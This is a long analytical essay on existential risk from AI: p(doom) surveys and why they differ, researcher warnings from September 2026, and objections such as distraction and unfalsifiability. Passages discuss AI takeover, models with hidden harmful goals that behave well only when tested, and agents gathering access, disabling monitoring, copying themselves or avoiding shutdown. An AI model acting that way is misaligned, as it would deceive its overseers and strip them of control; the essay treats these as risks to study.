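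The first premise is harder to defend than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues imagine research groups that work separately and each behave sensibly, but whose results become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender can call the failure to foresee the combination a frailty, but if every failure to foresee harm counts, the premise is true of any harmful technology and gives no guidance on what to do.

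The conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because one good way to reduce a risk isn't a reason to neglect another unless there is too little money or talent for both, and the argument doesn't show that there is. People also need to study dangerous scenarios to learn which weaknesses matter most. For example, a safety team that had never considered whether a model might behave well only during tests would have little reason to guard against its own tendency to trust good test results.

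Some human weaknesses may be impossible to remove. Even careful people can be too slow to supervise a system that works much faster than they do, and even careful experts can be badly wrong. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on AI, disagree so widely about its dangers that at least one of them must be fundamentally mistaken. Better training and stricter rules would not show which one, so safeguards have to work even if the people who design them have misjudged the risk.

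## Reading surveys, forecasts and personal estimates of the risk

Published estimates of existential risk from AI, known in the field as *p(doom)* (short for "probability of doom"), range from almost nothing to near certainty. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why their estimates differ so much. Since "doom" has no fixed meaning, an estimate is of little use unless readers know what event the person had in mind and by what date.

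### The main surveys

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, as well as a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

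The median has been at least 5% in every published round since 2016. Opinion may have been that stable, or people may write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but not negligible". AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and says the results are still to come, so the most quoted figure in the debate predates nearly all of today's AI agents.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the risk was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine of them gave 70% or more.

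A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question about their worries, rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts in a *Delphi study*, a method in which experts typically see a summary of one another's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged AI to be a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). They assessed each risk under two scenarios. MIT Sloan describes the catastrophic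 risks as far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a tournament for experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars.

| Survey | Who answered | Question, with any time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", either ever or within 100 years | Median 5% for each version |
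| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same outcome, ever | Median 10% |
| Summit survey, 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
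| UCL | 3,718 AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| MIT and Queensland, 2026 | 272 AI risk experts | How serious each AI risk is under two scenarios | Catastrophic risks far above tolerable levels |

The summit question doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about and was mostly thinking of indirect routes, such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The 25% is therefore an estimate of total existential risk this century. Quoting it as the risk from AI overstates what the respondents said, though AI probably accounts for most of it.

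UCL's 3.4% is a share of people, not a probability, so it is easy to misread in the other direction. A researcher could think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fraud. Karanam's team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as separate worries. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 8.4%, so Karanam is right that most researchers worry more about something else. But an open question about people's top worry is not enough to support the article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not".

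### Why the figures can't be compared directly

Suppose someone thinks that there is an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a 20% chance that superintelligence would lead to an existential catastrophe if it arrived. If there is no danger without superintelligence, the overall risk is

0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

Suppose this person also thinks that only a quarter of such catastrophes would kill everyone, that superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and that any disaster would follow soon after. The person could then give four interviewers four different figures.

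| What the interviewer asks about | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence | | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 4% |
| Extinction within ten years | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 2% |

The same person gave the first and last answers without changing their mind, but a newspaper could present those answers as a disagreement between an alarmist and a sceptic.

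Real estimates differ in the same way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gives about a 35% chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, so Shlegeris's p(doom) could be 35% or 9%, depending on whether "doom" includes living under AI rule.

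People answering the same survey don't always have the same event in mind. One person at the February summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed. The median of 59 such answers therefore combines estimates of different events.

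### Who answers, and how the wording changes the answer

Only about 15% of the researchers that AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich complains that many of the questions take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some tell respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. If researchers like Dietterich decline while worried ones take part, the median risk estimate will be too high.

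AI Impacts has a good answer to part of this. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. It also looked separately at people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined out of fear of AI, but their median was also 5%. The three questions on extinction or disempowerment don't contain the assumption that Dietterich dislikes, and the answers to them were much the same.

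These checks can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. But even if all of them believed the risk was zero, some 1,300 published AI researchers would still put it at 5% or more. The survey therefore refutes the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%.

The summit survey has a more obvious selection problem, since nearly everyone who attends a summit on existential risk thinks the risk is large. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then circulated memos promoting some of those ideas before polling the attendees. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

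A group shaped by selection bias can still be right, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteers, typically junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They were clearly more worried than most people, but their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. People who follow a subject closely may be both more worried and better informed, and a survey can't separate the worry from the knowledge.

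The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 10% for the question about losing control of AI and 5% for the broader question about AI advances of any kind. The broader estimate should be at least as high, because it includes every catastrophe caused by loss of control. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Rounding may also exaggerate the difference, since someone whose estimate is slightly above 5% will often write 10%.

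The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a 2023 study. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. Other respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see why they would write 5%. AI Impacts also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and should have had time to notice such an error, give slightly higher figures. These replies are reasonable, and the effect may be hard to replicate. But the lightning examples could have lowered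 answers just as percentages may raise them, so we can't tell from the experiment which format gives more accurate answers. If changing the format can change an answer by a factor of 750,000, many respondents probably had no settled opinion.

### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 tournament was meant to improve on surveys by having participants debate their forecasts. The 169 participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams over several months, explaining their reasoning and trying to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. At the end, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%). Individuals differed far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

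The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and had them study and debate the question for several weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The debate achieved so little partly because the two groups mostly agreed about the near future. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the most useful one would have closed only about 5% of the gap. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics began with how rarely anything wipes out a species as numerous and adaptable as ours, and wanted very strong evidence before moving far from that. The worried group thought this record was a poor guide to the first arrival of something more intelligent than people. Neither side was ignoring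 facts that the other could supply, so exchanging facts didn't help much.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive slowly enough for society to adapt during this century, but they weren't confident that it would end well.

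If superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk depend on the pace of AI, they should have changed by 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028. The median expert expects this by 2030, and the public's median is 2037. The panel and the question differ from those in 2022, so this result doesn't show what these superforecasters think about extinction. But the 2022 estimate of 0.38% relied partly on slow AI progress, so anyone who still cites it should check whether the people who gave it still expect progress to be slow.

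Experts have a mixed record too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one version of the set. The 2030 forecast looks far too low, though it could still prove right because later versions may be harder.

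People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate the danger by the same amount. Someone could be surprised every year by what AI can do and still be right that people will keep control of it. Political forecasters can be tested on thousands of past elections, and forecasters of AI abilities on hundreds of results, but there is no past case on which to test a forecaster of human extinction.

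### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

Field tested another explanation, that experts who dismiss the risk haven't encountered the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academic researchers. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

People who were less familiar with such ideas tended to worry less. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

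Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a small but real negative correlation (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring this figure gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the differences in opinion. Some of the correlation may arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample also includes about ten professional safety researchers, whose work explains both their familiarity with the terms and their worry about the risk.

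Field's own experiment is a further reason for caution. Each participant read one of four texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and then answered the questions again. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. This suggests that simply telling sceptics the arguments won't change their minds, although reading a short passage is a weak test of what a year's study might do.

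Field's respondents also agreed with each other more than the dispute between Yampolskiy and LeCun would suggest. About 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated. These percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have held both views, which is a reasonable position that can't be expressed as a p(doom).

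### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one of the posts, which had 24 million views within two days. In it Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

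Several researchers at leading companies then supported the warning, including Evan Hubinger, whom Common Dreams describes as an alignment science lead at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, a figure that spread worldwide, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that in October Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, whose theorem about keeping options open is a standard argument for instrumental convergence, gave odds of one in three within ten years, but added that "It depends on what we do next".

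Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board the day after Coxon resigned. He saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". This isn't a p(doom), because it doesn't estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence in that way, and "most people could die" doesn't mean that everyone will.

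The ten-year figures are also hard to set beside estimates that run to 2100. If Hubinger's 10% applied to every decade, the risk over the 74 years to 2100 would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

But if all the danger lies in the next ten years, because by then people will have either solved the problem or lost, the risk to 2100 is also just over 10%. Hubinger could therefore be much more worried than the typical person at the February summit, or less worried. Turner's one in three would imply a 95% risk by 2100 if it applied to every decade. This suggests that anyone who holds such a view but doesn't think extinction is almost certain must think the danger is concentrated in the next few years.

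The people who made these statements chose to speak up, as did the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, so their warnings don't show what share of researchers agree. The warnings still carry some weight that a general survey lacks, because these people have worked inside the leading companies and may have seen models that the public hasn't. If Coxon's claim about private fears is true, public statements also understate the concern. An anonymous survey of each company's staff could test the claim fairly cheaply.

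Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figures are among the most quoted, calls such numbers guesses. Scribner likewise includes the remark that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". In a 2024 comment collected in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hinton said he thought the risk was more than 50% but usually gave a figure of 10–20% to take account of colleagues who thought it was lower. Adjusting an estimate this way is modest, but it makes a set of estimates harder to interpret. If ten experts each adjust their figure towards what the other nine think, their answers will be close together partly because they share opinions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from ten independent estimates.

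### Whether such numbers should influence policy

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact even with few past cases, because they understand the physics well. No comparable theory exists for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as feelings expressed as numbers. A number such as 10% looks like a measurement, so a minister may trust it as much as a flood forecast.

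Carlsmith sets out the steps of his calculation, so critics can challenge any one of them, which they can't do with a survey answer that gives only a figure, such as 5%.

AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing. Whether they let companies build ever stronger AI or restrict them, they are betting on whether the risk is small enough. AI Impacts would rather ministers heard the guesses of many informed people than relied on their own without admitting it.

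A simple calculation shows how much there is to this reply. Suppose an existential catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A safety rule costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk, which is *p*. The rule is worth adopting if

p × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1

or in other words if *p* is above 1%. Taken at face value, the tournament experts' 3%, AI Impacts' 5% and the summit's 25% all favour the rule, so a minister choosing among them needn't worry about which is right. The superforecasters' 0.38% counts against it. If the rule cost only a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and all four would favour it.

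The estimates are therefore accurate enough for only some decisions. They could justify modest precautions, such as making companies report serious incidents, because almost any figure in the surveys is high enough to warrant them. They can't settle whether to halt AI development for a decade. A halt would sacrifice so much that the answer might depend on whether the risk is 2% or 20%, and no survey is accurate enough to distinguish the two.

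The claim that every decision implies a probability holds only if the cost and effect of the rule are taken as given. A government that rejects the rule may think the risk is below 1%, but it may instead believe that the rule wouldn't work or that rivals would ignore it. A minister who doubts that a rule would work won't be persuaded by a higher p(doom).

Some surveys ask people what risk they would accept instead of asking for a probability. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the American national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. The respondents are used to weighing danger against advantage, and 47% had worked for the Defense Department, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The Future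 of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI training, supported the work, so the survey's questions deserve the same scrutiny as those of AI Impacts.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This may be more useful to a politician than a median probability because it is an opinion about what to do, but it is harder to argue with. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both want to slow down, the first because a 1% chance of losing everything seems intolerable. New evidence that the risk was only 1% might change the second person's mind but not the first's.

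## Weighing the objections to raising existential risk at all

Some critics object to discussing existential risk from AI, whatever its probability. They argue that the subject distracts people from harms AI already causes, that no evidence could refute the claim, or that those who raise it profit from the alarm. Someone could accept all three objections and still believe that AI might end humanity, because none of them shows that a premise of the argument for the risk is false.

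### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Swoboda and colleagues count among the main critics, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy. Thorstad makes a similar case and adds that politicians can use distant dangers to hide their failure to deal with present ones.

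Swoboda and colleagues, who also examine the arguments from checkpoints and human frailty, reconstruct this one as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
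3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were already powerful, and the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. Politicians are still addressing current problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

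The California example is weaker than it looks, because lawmakers still spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with today's harms but do nothing about a system that seeks power.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that present harms and existential risk only appear to compete for scarce resources, since work on safe machines can help with both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that present harms can make other existential risks worse. Misinformation, for instance, could make it harder for governments to cooperate in a pandemic. But the two causes overlap only partly, so regulators still have to divide their staff between them. A regulator with ten inspectors who sends two to examine the most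 advanced models has only eight left to look at biased hiring software.

The philosopher Huw Price proposes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a crude ceiling taken from commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that ceiling.

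This is a good reply to the Nature editorial, which dismissed the subject altogether. It doesn't settle how many inspectors the subject deserves.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

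Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed their ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
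| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the critics, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not replicate in the third and largest study. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they had read.

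The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a government has to divide a limited budget among dangers, while a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to track grants, staff and parliamentary time instead of opinions.

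### What persuades people to act

Another objection comes from people who want governments to reduce existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction are a poor way to win public support because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

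An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This forced them to choose between messages, which ordinary ratings don't. Messages about jobs were the most compelling, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, though it rose to fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

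An unpersuasive message can still be true, so the result is not evidence about the size of the risk. It may also be out of date, since the test took place almost a year before Coxon's widely read resignation post. But the result matters to campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for wider rules on AI. However, voters who are worried about jobs may get a law that only addresses jobs, and retraining grants would do nothing to stop an agent from disabling its monitoring. The jobs theme also has a drawback of its own, because people in focus groups often saw protecting their employment as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

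### Whether any evidence could count against the claim

The next objection is that the belief that AI will kill everyone is unscientific. The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of it in a 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, where he asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?"

Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares on similar grounds. They ask only for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

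The final outcome can't be usefully tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that nobody can run an experiment that ends in extinction, and that survivors who haven't recovered after some finite time might still recover later. It recommends testing the intermediate steps instead. Most of Carlsmith's premises can be tested this way.

| Premise | What would make it more likely | What would make it less likely |
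|---|---|---|
| Possibility and incentives | Agents finish long, untidy jobs alone, and businesses pay for them | Progress on such jobs stalls for years, or businesses prefer specialised tools |
| Alignment difficulty | Models with good safety training still behave worse when they think nobody is grading them | Researchers reliably find harmful goals that colleagues have planted in models, and can remove them |
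| Power-seeking | Agents gather access or block correction during ordinary work | Agents leave such opportunities alone, even when they don't suspect a test |
| Disempowerment | Operators discover rogue agents too late to contain them | Operators repeatedly catch them while a response can still work |
| Catastrophe | Mostly a judgement about values and permanence | The same |

Some of this evidence already exists. The o3 experiment and the Hugging Face break-in support the middle premises, while the broad gains from a small amount of good training count against the claim that alignment is difficult.

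A harder case is a model that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and gives it a test that a harmless model always passes. If the test catches 60% of hidden goals, a pass should lower the 30% to about 15%. If it catches only 5%, a pass should lower it to about 29%. Good behaviour therefore proves little when tests are poor. But it isn't fair to count bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of cunning, because a test can't raise the probability of a hidden goal whichever way it comes out.

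The charge of unfalsifiability holds against anyone who reasons like that, and against near-certainty about systems that nobody has built. It also applies to Andreessen's argument that AI can't have goals because it isn't alive. If being alive is the requirement, nothing a machine does could prove him wrong.

Agreeing on what to measure isn't enough either. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, started from the problem that people draw different conclusions from the same measurements of AI's research ability. It helps if they say beforehand which findings would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate in which one of the main questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself,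 acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that such a finding would make them more worried.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the claim that AI poses an existential risk is too vague to assess. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus, the virus is the direct hazard, and better public health would protect people whoever designed it. This is a good reason to spend more on public health, but the argument is weaker for an AI system that chooses its own methods, because defenders might prepare for a virus and face something else. Benthall treats AI domination as a separate question and wants social scientists to study how people could resist it, for example by cutting off the system's energy and spare parts.

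### Who gains from the alarm

Andreessen also attacks the motives of those who warn about AI. He compares them to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, who included "Baptists" who sincerely wanted the ban and "bootleggers" who got rich from it. In his account, the AI bootleggers include companies that want rules to keep out competitors, and safety researchers who are "paid to be doomers". Benthall notes that the warnings of September 2026 came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

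The companies' conduct gives people a reason to be suspicious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10–25% and kept building AI. They may not believe their own figures, or they may believe them and think a rival would build the same thing less carefully. Their conduct doesn't show which explanation is right.

Critics have interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI and Barnett and colleagues run an AI company. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of sceptics, but later say that they can't in good faith comment on ulterior motives. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone to take part in the debate.

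Motive matters most when listeners have to take somebody's word. An estate agent who says a roof is sound deserves less trust than a neighbour with nothing to sell, but a buyer can check a surveyor's report even if the agent supplies it. Readers have to take Altman's estimate of the risk on trust, along with the part of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's premises, and they would be no weaker if he had been paid well to write them.

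Considering a speaker's motives can also make a statement more credible, if the speaker loses something by making it. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, which is some evidence of sincerity. But sincere people can be wrong, and Andreessen himself concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer.

### Where the two sides actually disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points where opposing arguments first diverge. They used language models to analyze what guests said about AI on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, including premises the speaker had left unstated. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sample chains without reservation.

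The researchers paired every optimistic chain about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The researchers then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all their others. The table compares each type's share of root disagreements with the share expected if people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise.

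| Type of premise | Example | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Personal AI assistants will block manipulation by other AI systems | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | People have found countermeasures to past technologies | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a disaster. More generally, optimists tend to see AI as something engineers design, while pessimists tend to think its abilities and failures emerge without anyone foreseeing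 them.

Guests on one podcast may not be a typical sample, and comparing optimists with pessimists about extinction leaves out critics who would rather discuss something else. Their objection is partly about whose suffering should come first, which no forecast can settle. The software may also have missed some conflicts over values, because speakers leave many of their values unstated. But the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate, where such conflicts could have surfaced, was also mainly about beliefs and forecasts.

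If that is right, research can narrow much of the disagreement, even if the people who argue in public never change their minds. But Koçak and colleagues warn that this may not stay true, because disputes about forecasts can become disputes about identity. Calling one side a cult, as Andreessen does, or calling the other side paid apologists makes that more likely.

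## What stories about robots lead people to expect

People told stories about dangerous artificial beings long before anyone could build a computer, and most of the public probably knows those stories better than the arguments of Carlsmith or Yudkowsky. Fear of AI that comes from films would be poor evidence of danger, but it would be a mistake to dismiss people's worry as science fiction if it has other causes.

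### From Frankenstein to The Matrix

Artificial servants in early stories could be friendly. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants who think, speak and serve him faithfully. According to the Royal Society's report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the standard story of a creation that turns on its maker is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Frankenstein's creature is made of flesh, but later writers gave machines the same role. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", and its robots rebel and destroy their masters. In *The Terminator* (1984), machines try to exterminate humanity, and in *The Matrix* (1999), they have already enslaved it.

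*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper criticising inflated claims about AI, describes a plot that many robot films share. A machine becomes aware of itself and wants to survive, but people treat it as inferior. The conflict grows until the machine, which is stronger and cleverer than they are, threatens all of humanity.

A robot's resentment makes more sense if the robot stands in for a mistreated person. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) observes that some screenwriters use cruelty to robots as a metaphor for racism or class division, and that the robots then revolt as oppressed people have done. Other fictional machines attack without having been mistreated. The central computer in *I, Robot* (2004), for example, tries to take over a city because it has concluded that people need protecting from themselves.

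Saffari and colleagues catalogued 108 robots from 134 popular films. A film needed only an IMDb score above 5 out of 10 to be included, though Altmeyer and colleagues call these the most highly rated science-fiction films. Of the robots, 74 had a humanoid shape, and 68 of those could interact with people almost as well as another person could.

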